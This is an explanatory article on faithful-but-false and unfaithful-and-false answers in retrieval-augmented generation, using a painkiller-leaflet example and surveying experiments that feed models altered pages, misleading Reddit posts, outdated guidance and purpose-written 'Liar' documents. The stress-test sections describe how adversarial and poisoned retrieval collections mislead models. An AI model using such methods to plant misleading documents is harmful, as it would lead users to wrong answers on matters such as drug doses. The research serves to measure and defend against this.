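# Answers that are both unfaithful and false, and answers that faithfully repeat a wrong source

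## What is the difference between an unfaithful answer and a wrong one?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. AI search engines work this way, as do many company help desks and research assistants. A reader can check separately whether an answer matches the documents and whether it is true.

When the documents are right, checking whether an answer is faithful to them and checking whether it is true mostly give the same result, so it's easy to run one check and assume the result of the other. The results can differ when a document contains a mistake or leaves something out. An answer that accurately repeats a document's mistake is faithful but false. An answer that departs from its document can also be false, even if the document was wrong.

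### How RAG works

A language model learns from a huge body of text, and its knowledge stays fixed after training. That knowledge doesn't include yesterday's news or a company's internal files, and some of it is wrong. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) the default way to address these problems. RAG leaves the model unchanged and looks up information for each question in an outside collection that people can update. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*.

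Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into short passages called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar content get similar lists, and the program stores the lists in an index.

The same embedding model also turns the question into numbers. The retriever then picks the few chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) describes this step as the system's main decision. The language model receives these chunks, called the context, along with the question and writes its answer.

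Some newer systems match exact words as well as meanings, and in newer "agentic" systems the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and how often. The stages are the same, as Tang and colleagues point out, but nobody schedules them in advance.

The retriever measures how close a passage is to the question. A passage with the wrong date is about as close as the same passage with the right date, and nothing in the basic procedure checks whether the date is correct. The model also keeps what it learned in training when it receives a context. Lewis and colleagues found that their system sometimes answered correctly when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer. So what an answer says can come from the context or from training, and either can be wrong.

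### Claims, faithfulness and truth

A claim is one checkable statement within an answer. The sentence "The heart pumps blood and regulates the oxygen supply to tissues" contains two claims, and one could be true without the other.

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) label each claim for faithfulness and factuality in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A claim is faithful if the retrieved documents entail it, meaning that they give enough evidence for it, even if the claim is a paraphrase or a plain inference. A claim is factual, or true, if established and verifiable knowledge supports it, whatever the retrieved documents contain.

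There are two ways to be unfaithful. The context can contradict the claim, or the claim can be absent from the context, which then gives no evidence either way. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, have a compact notation for this. They wrote it for the reference answers in question-answering tests, but it carries over to retrieved documents. Let R be the reference text and c the claim:

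- R ⊨ c means that the text gives sufficient evidence for the claim (faithful).
- R ⊨ ¬c means that the text contradicts the claim (unfaithful by contradiction).
- If neither holds, the claim is absent from the text (unfaithful by absence).

The absence of support is a weaker condition than contradiction. A text that contradicts a claim also fails to support it, but most of the things a text fails to support are things it never touches. (This assumes that the retrieved documents agree with each other. If one chunk has one figure and the next chunk has another, the context both supports and contradicts the same claim.)

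Truth also has a third value, because some claims are impossible to check. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore labeled claims as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and separately as true, false or unverifiable. For their experiments, they merged "contradicted" and "unsupported" into a single unfaithful label and dropped the unverifiable claims, which leaves four combinations.

### One leaflet, four outcomes

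A hypothetical painkiller has a safe maximum of 4 tablets a day. A patient asks a RAG system for the maximum daily dose, and the retriever finds the painkiller's leaflet.

Suppose first that the leaflet gives the correct dose, 4. If the model answers "4", the answer is faithful and true. If it answers "6", the answer is unfaithful, because it contradicts the leaflet, and also false. When the leaflet is right about the dose, comparing the model's figure with the leaflet also shows whether the figure is true.

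The checks can still disagree about things that the leaflet omits. If the model warns the patient not to take a second product with the same ingredient, and this is good advice that isn't in the leaflet, the claim is a true addition, meaning that it is unfaithful but true. If the model instead adds that the tablets are safe with any amount of alcohol, and the leaflet has no information about alcohol, the claim is another double failure. It is false, and it is unfaithful because nothing in the leaflet supports it.

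Now suppose the leaflet has a misprint, with an 8 where the 4 should be. A model that answers "8" has done what a RAG system is supposed to do, but the patient gets twice the safe dose. This is a propagated source error. A model that answers "4", perhaps because it learned the right figure in training, contradicts the leaflet but is correct. Its answer is also a true addition in the broad sense of a true claim that the context doesn't support.

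A model that answers "6" contradicts the leaflet and is still wrong. Only one figure is right, so an answer can differ from the misprint and also be false. This is easy to overlook, because once you know about the misprint, any departure from the leaflet can look like a correction.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Leaflet has 4, answer is "4" | **Propagated source error:** leaflet has 8, answer is "8" |
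| Unfaithful | **True addition:** leaflet has 8, answer is "4"; or the answer adds a correct warning that the leaflet lacks | **Double failure:** leaflet has 4 or 8, answer is "6" |

The two boxes on the right are the two cases at issue. A faithfulness check passes an answer that repeats the source's error. It flags an answer that is both unfaithful and false, but it also flags a harmless true addition, so the flag alone doesn't show whether an answer is true. A truth check rejects both "8" and "6" without distinguishing between them, although they need different repairs. Correcting the leaflet fixes the "8" but may have no effect on the "6".

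To judge whether an answer is unfaithful or false, we need to write out its claim in full. If the correct leaflet also lists a maximum of 2 tablets for children, and the model answers "2" to an adult, the full claim is that the adult maximum is 2, which the leaflet contradicts. Fadeeva and colleagues describe this kind of error, where the model picks the wrong item from a good document, as faithful but incorrect. However, their own faithfulness check attaches the question to a short answer before comparing it with the documents. Attributing a claim to its source can also change the label. If the leaflet misprints the maximum as 8, "the maximum is 8" is false, but "the leaflet gives a maximum of 8" is both faithful and true.

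### How the vocabulary got tangled

Most research on this uses the word "hallucination", but not always with the same meaning. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give an example in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. A model is given a source that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked for his address, it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real one. A researcher on summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it's true.

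The term "hallucination" came into the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation that had nothing to do with the original sentence. The lasting distinction between two types came from summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and divided the unfaithful parts into intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the document, and extrinsic ones, which add material that the document lacks. One article covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. A summary that called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" was an intrinsic hallucination, because Khan and the office both appear in the article, but not the claim that he had held it. A summary that dated the election to 2016 was an extrinsic hallucination, even though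 the date was correct.

Maynez and colleagues knew that an unfaithful summary could still be true. They had annotators judge truth in a separate round, using Wikipedia and Google, and they wrote that a "factual hallucination" could be intrinsic or extrinsic. However, they instructed annotators to count a summary as not factual if it contradicted its article. That shortcut is sensible for BBC news, but applied to the leaflet with the misprint, it would make the correct answer "4" count as false.

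Two years later, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the terms the definitions that most later work repeats. Intrinsic now meant that the output contradicts the source, and extrinsic that the output can't be verified from the source. This division differs slightly from the earlier one, since the article about Goldsmith neither contradicts nor confirms that Khan was once mayor. The survey also warned that some authors treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing.

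When chatbots arrived, people began asking them questions without giving them a source document. In response, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed two new categories in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or has no basis in them, such as the statement that Edison invented the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or the context, or is inconsistent with itself. They include in this second category a summary that puts the source of the Nile in the mountain ranges of central Africa, when the passage puts it in the Great Lakes region. But if the passage is right, the summary is also false, so it belongs in both categories. Assigning each error to only one category tends to hide answers that are both unfaithful and false.

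Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination, that hallucination and factuality should be kept separate. They define hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or input, and factuality as correctness against an outside authority, which needs its own tests. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the most recent Summer Games. After Paris 2024 that answer is false, but it isn't a hallucination because it matches the training data. In another example, a document says the 2024 Games took place on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The Games did take place in Paris, but the answer is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

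Bang and colleagues' best argument for separate tests is that the remedies differ. Having a model decline to answer when its confidence is low will reduce hallucination but won't add to its knowledge. Giving it documents through RAG can make it more factual, though they add that someone may still have to check the results by hand. The weakness is their reliance on training data, which outsiders usually can't see, so they had to assume that it included Wikipedia.

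Fadeeva and colleagues disagree with the definition in HalluLens. They argue that in RAG "hallucination" should refer to factual errors, and that a true statement from outside the context shouldn't count. For the leaflet with the misprint, the HalluLens definition makes "4" a hallucination but not "8", while the one Fadeeva and colleagues prefer does the reverse.

Liu and colleagues try to settle the disagreement by having every test state what it treats as the true state of the world and which source takes precedence in a conflict. That would help, but their worked example for RAG stipulates that the retrieved documents are factually correct and override everything else. Under those settings, a propagated source error can't exist, because any misprint in the documents counts as true. Their framework allows other settings, but test designers have to choose them deliberately.

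In the sense that Ji and colleagues gave them, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" both describe ways of being unfaithful, and a claim of either type can be true or false. It is therefore a mistake, though a natural one, to match "intrinsic" with faithfulness and "extrinsic" with factuality. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the context dates the founding of Google to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is an intrinsic hallucination but correct. For the extrinsic type, Valjakka and colleagues state that "extrinsic to the source" and "factually incorrect" are not synonyms. HalluLens adds to the confusion by redefining "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the training data. Neither term, as Ji and colleagues use it, covers the answer "8", because that answer is faithful.

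### Labelling a long answer

A real answer usually contains more than one number, and it can mix all four kinds of claim. Suppose the leaflet with the misprint also correctly advises taking the tablets with food. A model could tell the patient to take them with food (faithful and true), take up to 8 a day (propagated source error), avoid other products with the same ingredient (true addition) and not worry about alcohol (double failure).

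Even a sentence can be too large a unit to judge as a whole. *Averaging Bias* (2026) split the sentences in two collections of summaries into their smallest claims and found about five per sentence. Under its strict rule, a sentence is faithful only if the source supports every claim in it. Maynez and colleagues give an example of a one-sentence summary that correctly supplied the year 2016 but also invented a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin.

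Labels for whole answers can even report a double failure when no single claim is both unsupported and false. Under the usual strict rules, one unsupported claim makes an answer unfaithful and one false claim makes it false. Without its remark about alcohol, the painkiller answer would get both labels, although its unsupported claim (the warning about other products) is true and its false claim (the 8 tablets) is in the leaflet. Someone reading those labels would look for something the model made up, when the actual fault is a printing error.

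## How often does a model repeat a retrieved document that is wrong?

If a model would have told the patient to take 8 tablets even without the leaflet, the leaflet's misprint did no extra harm. To measure the harm from a wrong document, researchers therefore first get the model's prior answer, which is its reply to the question with no documents. They then add a document they know is wrong and ask again. A disagreement between the document and the prior answer is called a knowledge conflict, and researchers count how often the model switches to the document's answer in these cases.

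In the experiments below, models gave up a right answer in about 30% to 90% of such cases. The range is wide because the experiments used different models, kinds of error and prompt wording.

### Altered web pages

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) contains 1,294 questions in six areas: drug doses, Olympic records, news, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote each question from a web page that contained the right answer. The researchers then changed the answer on the page. They multiplied doses, records and figures in the news by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. For names and places, they had a model write a slight, a significant and a comical variant, such as Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle and Blob Lawnface for Bob Green.

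Six models received the altered pages with an ordinary RAG prompt, which told them to use the retrieved context to answer the question. Where the prior answer was right and the page was wrong, GPT-4o gave the page's answer 60.8% of the time and kept its own 32.7% of the time. Claude Opus gave the page's answer 31.3% of the time and kept its own 58.5% of the time. Each model's remaining answers matched neither. The other four models repeated the page in 40% to 63% of cases. Models repeat the page less often as the altered answer gets more far-fetched and as their confidence in the prior answer rises.

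A model could do well on this test by ignoring documents altogether, so Wu and colleagues also looked at cases where the page was correct and the model's prior answer was wrong. Claude Opus and GPT-4o both switched to the page's answer about 90% of the time. So Claude Opus's lower rate of repeating errors doesn't come from generally disregarding documents.

The paper's text also lists a "context bias" of 15.7% for Claude Opus, which is half of 31.3%, and the other models' figures in that list are halved too. The list probably averages over two groups of cases. In one group, only the prior answer was right, so repeating the page was an error. In the other, only the page was right, so repeating it was correct and added nothing to the bias. The accuracy figures support this explanation, because the 74.3% listed for Claude Opus is exactly midway between its 58.5% in the first group and its 90.1%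 in the second. The 31.3% figure is the one to use for how often a wrong page displaces a right answer. It is also the only one of the two comparable with GPT-4o's 60.8%, which is rounded to "over 60%" in the paper's abstract.

The 60.8% also mostly covers older facts, while recent events are one of the main reasons for using RAG. It includes only questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly without help, which were 46.7% of all the questions but only 8.8% of those about news.

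### Why the baseline matters

A model can also abandon a correct answer when nothing is wrong with its documents. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) measured how often this happens on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 49 correctly.

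Each question then came with three passages, in four mixes ranging from all correct to all false. The correct passages were from Wikipedia. Llama wrote the false ones, with instructions to contradict the right answer plausibly and in a confident, encyclopedic tone. The prompt included an instruction to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

Yigit-Sert's main measure is the parametric override rate. ("Parametric" refers to what a model has stored in its parameters during training.) Let W be the set of questions that the model answers correctly with no documents, and E the questions in W that it gets wrong once it has the passages. Then

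override rate = |E| / |W|

For GPT-4o, W has 74 questions, and the published rates correspond to these counts:

| Passages | Right answers lost, of 74 | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 28 | 37.8% |
| Two correct, one false | 31 | 41.9% |
| One correct, two false | 34 | 45.9% |
| Three false | 42 | 56.8% |

GPT-4o lost 56.8% of its right answers when given false passages, but the false information accounts for only about 19 percentage points of that, or 14 questions. GPT-4o also lost 28 right answers when every passage was correct, so losses of that size can't be blamed on false information and have to be subtracted. Medical researchers do the same when they subtract the headache rate among patients on a placebo from the rate among patients on a drug. For Llama the difference is smaller, about 15 points. Both numbers are rough because they rest on so few questions.

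Correct passages may have done so much damage because some of them didn't contain the answer. Yigit-Sert picked passages by how well their words matched the question and its correct answer, cut them to their first three or four sentences, and suggests that some may have been noisy or incomplete. A model that has to use a passage without the answer may hedge, even if the passage is accurate and on topic. Yigit-Sert marked a reply as wrong if it failed to express the correct fact, so a hedge could count as a lost answer.

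A second measure, confidence inflation, fits this explanation. Yigit-Sert scored the wording of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive), then subtracted the average score when the model was given correct passages from the average when it was given false ones. For GPT-4o the result was 1.6. Because the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers with correct passages must have averaged about 0.4 or less, so most were hedged, while most of those with false passages were firm. In one case, a model that had correctly put the number of neurons in the human brain at about 86 billion stated that it was about 97 billion. The 19-point figure counts a hedge and a firm falsehood as the same failure, so it probably understates how much the false passages increased firm falsehoods.

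The override rate also counts any wrong answer, whether or not it matches the false passages. It is therefore an upper limit on propagated source errors. (Yigit-Sert's third measure, the poison ratio curve, plots accuracy on all 100 questions against the share of false passages. Accuracy falls for both models as the share rises.)

The baseline probably matters less in ClashEval, because each page contained an answer. GPT-4o answered 94.1% of the questions correctly with the unaltered pages, so those pages could have turned few of its right answers into wrong ones.

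### Misleading posts from Reddit

Software created all the errors discussed so far. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead uses misleading text written by people. Its dataset, RAGuard, has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated, and 16,331 Reddit posts on the same subjects. The model has to label each claim true or false.

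To sort the posts, Zeng and colleagues showed them to GPT-4 one at a time and asked whether it agreed with the claim based on the post. They labelled a post misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. That gave them 1,812 misleading posts, covering 788 of the claims.

With no documents, GPT-4o judged 67.3% of claims correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 74.5% correctly. With only misleading posts to go on, their scores were 46.0% and 36.0%. All eight models in the test scored below 50%, which is worse than tossing a coin, even though the prompt had warned them that the context was not always relevant or correct. On average they lost 43.5% of their original accuracy. (The paper's own average, 46.5%, fits its table only without the smallest model.)

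Part of these large drops comes from how the posts were selected. Zeng and colleagues chose the posts because they had already misled one language model, so it's not surprising that they misled others. Also, the scores without documents cover all 2,648 claims, while the scores with misleading posts cover only the 788 claims that have such a post, and those claims may have been harder even without the posts.

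Zeng and colleagues also note that the misleading posts in RAGuard rarely contain outright falsehoods. In one example, a candidate makes a claim about job growth in the 2000s, and the post gives accurate figures for 2024. A model that rejects the claim because of this post has applied correct figures to the wrong years, but it hasn't repeated an error in its source. RAGuard therefore measures something broader than how often models repeat their sources' errors.

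The effects were much smaller in the paper's most realistic tests, where an ordinary retriever searched the whole collection. When it chose one post per claim, it returned a misleading one for 21.3% of claims. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 4.4. When it chose five, 44.8% of claims had at least one misleading post. GPT-4o lost only 1.4 points, but DeepSeek R1 lost 12.

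Zeng and colleagues also gave 64 of the claims to four people. With the posts, the two who had only basic political knowledge did better, the two experts did about the same, and the language models did worse. Four people are too few to establish how humans in general compare with the models.

### Harmful health pages

Human assessors have already judged some collections of web pages on health questions for correctness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Each question had some pages that agreed with the medical consensus ("helpful") and some that contradicted it ("harmful").

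They added six kinds of adversarial documents, which a language model had written to mislead. Some were reworded versions of harmful pages, and others were helpful pages with the facts reversed. The most effective kind, called Liar, was written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of correct answers when the model received one document and a neutrally worded question.

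| Document | General health, GPT-4.1 | General health, GPT-5 | COVID-19, GPT-4.1 | COVID-19, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful page | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Liar document | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

On general health questions, a single harmful page from the real web lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 88.9% to 37.7%. Amirshahi and colleagues didn't limit the comparison to questions the model already knew, but GPT-4.1 missed only three of the 27 questions when it had no documents, so gaps in its knowledge can explain only a small part of the drop. The four other models in the study, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3, showed the same pattern.

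Wrong documents affected all the models less on questions about COVID-19. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers did more to train the models against misinformation about the pandemic than against, say, the idea of putting toothpaste on pimples. That's plausible, but the study didn't test it directly, and the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

The user's wording also affected accuracy. When the question assumed the wrong answer, for example by attributing it to the user's doctor, GPT-4.1's accuracy with a harmful page on general health fell to 32.6%. It was 50.9% when the wording leaned towards the right answer.

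### When good and bad documents arrive together

Real retrievers usually return several documents. Amirshahi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with mixtures of helpful and bad documents and found that one helpful document improves accuracy a great deal but doesn't cancel out one bad one. On general health questions whose wording favoured the right answer, accuracy was 97.4% with a helpful document alone and 1.7% with a Liar document alone. With both, it was 39.1% when the helpful document came first and 45.0% when it came second.

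With ten passages, whether GPT-4.1 answered correctly depended largely on which kind of passage was in the majority. It was right almost every time when eight passages were helpful and two were harmful or adversarial. When eight were Liar passages and two were helpful, it was right about 4% of the time on general health, even with favourable wording.

Amirshahi and colleagues also had a standard ranking model choose the ten passages from their full collection. About 94% of the passages it chose for general health were adversarial, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on neutral questions dropped to 13.0%. But 1,374 of the 1,778 documents in that collection were adversarial before any ranking, so the test is closer to a search engine that an attacker has already filled with bad pages. It doesn't show that search engines in general will rank bad pages above good ones.

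The other experiments also found that wrong documents mislead models less when correct or related documents accompany them. In Yigit-Sert's study, GPT-4o lost 14 more right answers with three false passages than with three correct ones, but only six more when one of the false passages was replaced with a correct one. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each altered page, GPT-4o's rate of repeating the error fell from 58.2% to 38.3%. Claude Opus's rate fell only from 28.7% to 23.7%, and the added documents also made it less likely to use correct information. When the original page was correct and the prior answer wrong, Claude Opus used the page 77.8% of the time instead of 90.1%. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a test of nine models including GPT-5, found that models went from adopting a planted false claim to rejecting it when a correct document was also present.

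### From test rates to everyday rates

None of these percentages is the share of everyday RAG answers that repeat a source's error. That share is a product of two numbers:

share of answers that repeat an error = share of questions with a wrong document × share of those in which the model repeats it

The experiments measure how often a model repeats a wrong document, but they make wrong documents artificially common. In ClashEval, most questions had ten altered versions of the page for each correct one, and Wu and colleagues state that their figures aren't meant to represent rates in real use. Suppose that a company's help desk retrieves a wrong document for 2% of questions and that its model repeats the error 60% of the time. Then 1.2% of its answers repeat an error from a retrieved document, which is far below 60% but may still be too many if the answers are about drug doses.

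The second number also depends on what kind of error the document contains. ClashEval's average includes absurd alterations that models often reject, so it may underestimate how often models repeat a subtle mistake. At the other extreme, models followed the Liar documents far more often than they followed real harmful pages. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) uses the quality of the evidence to reconcile two seemingly contradictory earlier results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another in a document, and models kept their prior answers 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) gave models fluent, coherent passages supporting the wrong answer, and models followed them 96% of the time.

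Real documents are more often out of date than deliberately falsified. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed, such as a drug treatment that doctors no longer routinely recommend. They gave models the old advice and counted only the questions that the model had answered correctly without it. With a neutral prompt, the old advice overturned 30% of a Llama model's right answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document in a conflict, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

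### Do newer models resist better?

ClashEval's models date from 2024 or earlier, and so do the two in Yigit-Sert's study. The evidence on later ones is mixed.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) offers the best evidence of improvement. For each of 3,629 questions about dated world events, the researchers wrote matching news-style passages, one true, one false and one without the answer. Their basic prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and told the model to give the answer it believed. For events before the models' training data ended, GPT-5.1, from November 2025, gave the false answer 42.7% of the time, compared with about 80% for DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1-mini.

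Part of that gap comes from differences in what the models know. These rates cover all the questions, and GPT-5.1 could answer 78% of them unaided, against 41% for DeepSeek-V3. A model that doesn't know the answer has little reason to reject the passage. Lai and Huang's counts also allow a rough comparison on just the questions that each model could answer unaided. On those, DeepSeek-V3 adopted the false answer about 63% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick about 70%, while GPT-5.1's rate must lie between 30% and 55%. So GPT-5.1's greater knowledge does not fully explain why it resisted better.

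GPT-5.1 lost its advantage on events after its training data ended, adopting 92.0% of the false answers. Release date doesn't fully explain the differences between models, because o4-mini came out seven months before GPT-5.1 and adopted even fewer false answers about the older events (33.9%).

The advantage also depends on the prompt. Lai and Huang tried a prompt that told the model to verify that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and then either answer from it or decline. On the older events, GPT-5.1's rate of adopting false answers rose from 42.7% to 74.8%, and o4-mini's rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. The false passages were coherent and relevant, so they could pass the check, and the prompt gave the passage priority over the model's own knowledge.

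Other results for recent models are less encouraging. In the health study, GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4.1 with harmful pages on general health and slightly worse with Liar documents. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that relied on its own knowledge but 33.7% when a highly plausible context contradicted that knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in these experiments, with outdated medical advice. A single outdated document overturned 74 (89%) of the 83 answers it had gotten right without documents.

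The difference between that 89% and GPT-4o's 60.8% in ClashEval doesn't show that models have got worse, because the documents were different and the results for Llama and Qwen show that the prompt alone can double the rate. GPT-5.5's result does show that a model can have excellent medical knowledge and still not reliably use it to reject an out-of-date document.

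## Why does a model follow a wrong document when it knows better?

GPT-5.5 readily gives up right answers for outdated medical advice. Some of this behaviour is a reasonable bet, because most documents are right, and a model that can't tell the good ones from the bad may do best to follow nearly all of them. The rest is probably a defect, since it depends on things that have no bearing on which answer is true, such as the phrasing of the question.

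### When following the document is the better bet

Suppose the model's prior answer is right with probability p and the document is right with probability s. The two disagree, and the question has one right answer, so at most one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the two cases that matter have these probabilities:

- the document is right and the prior answer is wrong: s(1 − p)
- the prior answer is right and the document is wrong: p(1 − s)

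The document's answer is the better bet when

s(1 − p) > p(1 − s)

Multiplying out gives s − sp > p − sp, so the rule simplifies to s > p. The model should go with whichever is more reliable.

If a model has p = 0.7 and a document has s = 0.9, the document's side is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and the model's side is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the document is almost four times as likely to be right. If s is 0.6 instead, the document's side is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the model's side is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the model should keep its own answer.

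With s = 0.9, a perfectly rational model follows the document whenever they disagree, including when the document is wrong. Experiments on knowledge conflicts include only the cases where the document is wrong, so this model would repeat 100% of the errors in them, even though no other policy would get more questions right overall with the same information.

A simple count shows the same thing. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 documents are wrong. A model that always follows its documents makes 20 errors. A more sceptical model rejects 60% of the wrong documents and, we generously assume, answers correctly each time it does. It still makes 8 errors by following the other wrong documents. It also rejects 3% of the 980 right documents in favour of a false answer of its own, which adds about 29 errors, for a total of about 37. The sceptical model therefore makes nearly twice as many errors in use, although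 it would do far better on a test made only of wrong documents.

To break even, it could reject no more than 12 of the 980 right documents, or about 1.2%. Alternatively, the documents could be worse. At these rejection rates, scepticism pays off once more than about 5% of documents are wrong. (The count treats all errors as equally costly, which isn't true if some of them are drug doses.)

The invented rates aren't far from a real model's. In ClashEval, Claude Opus kept its prior answer 58.5% of the time when that answer was right and the page was wrong, and 4.2% of the time when the answer was wrong and the page was right.

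### Plausibility and confidence

A good bettor would vary s and p by question, lowering s when a figure is absurd and raising p when a fact is well known. Wu and colleagues tested whether models do this.

To gauge plausibility, the researchers measured how far each altered value was from the original. They used a logarithmic scale for doses, records and news figures, the number of years for dates, and three grades from slight to comical for names and places. They plotted how often the model gave the page's answer at each distance and fitted a straight line. Models followed the page less often as the altered value got further from the original. The models that did best on the whole test followed pages less to begin with, and their rate of following fell faster with distance. For alterations of the same size, Claude Opus followed the wrong page about 30% less than GPT-4o.

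Researchers asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The original page gave 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the page. When the researchers changed the page to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45. When they changed it to 3, 12 or 300 mg, it went back to 20, which was also wrong. A filter like this catches a tenfold error more easily than a believable one, so it probably offers little protection against a misprint that turns 4 tablets into 8.

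Wu and colleagues used token probabilities to measure a model's confidence in its prior answer. A model writes an answer in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each one. The researchers averaged these probabilities (on a log scale) over the prior answer, sorted the answers into ten equal ranges of probability, and calculated how often the model switched to the page's answer in each range. They could do this only for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, whose token probabilities are available.

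The slopes ran from −0.1 to −0.45. At −0.45, each 10-point rise in the probability of the prior answer goes with a 4.5-point fall in the rate of following the page. The adjustment is in the right direction but gradual, whereas the rule s > p would produce a sharp switch at some level of confidence, at least for documents of equal quality.

There is a good reason not to lean too heavily on token probabilities, though. They measure how sure the model is of its wording, and they can be much higher than its chance of being right:

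| Model | Average token probability of prior answer | Prior answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 46.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.3% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 22.8% |

If Llama 3 used its token probability as p, its estimate of its own accuracy would be three times too high. Saying that a model "knows better" can therefore mislead, because the researchers know which prior answers are right, while the model has only a rough and inflated signal.

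Wu and colleagues also used the signal to choose between answers. They had each model answer with and without the page, ranked each answer's token probability against others of the same kind, and kept the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. The paper halves its bias figures. With the halving undone, GPT-4o followed a wrong page over a right prior answer about 21% of the time, down from 61%, but kept a wrong prior answer against a right page about 17% of the time, up from 4%.

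That trade is worthwhile in ClashEval, where wrong pages are common, but it would be a bad one in the example with 20 wrong documents in 1,000. If GPT-4o's rates were the same there, the correction would save about 4 right answers and lose about 67.

### What the prompt seems to ask for

The betting account doesn't easily explain some newer results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested five models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. When a single false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Many of the films and books were obscure, so the models may often not have known the right answer. But if the models were weighing s against p, they should have followed the false sentence less often when the subject was famous. The rates barely changed for the most famous third of the subjects,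 measured by Wikipedia page views, and four of the five models still followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time.

The models still had the right answers. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge but left the false sentence in place, they repeated its claim between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. A false sentence followed by a question resembles a reading exercise, where the answer is supposed to come from the text. The models may be answering "Who was the director, according to this text?" when the experimenter meant "Who was the director?"

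In another version of the test, the model answered the question first. The experimenter then told it that a new source disagreed, gave it the false sentence and asked again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. In this version, how famous the fact was did matter for all five models. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 84.6% of the obscure facts and 53.8% of the famous ones. So models do weigh a document against what they learned in training, but much more when they have already stated their own answer.

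Wu and colleagues found something similar when they gave GPT-4 either a strict prompt to rely only on the context or a loose one to use reasonable judgement. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the context less often, and its confidence in its prior answer had more effect on whether it did.

The wording of a question can affect whether a model follows a false document, even when the wording adds no evidence about the answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital. They varied the form of the question while keeping the false statement the same. How often Qwen3-14B gave the capital it remembered differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question and a sentence to complete that began "Of course, the capital of".

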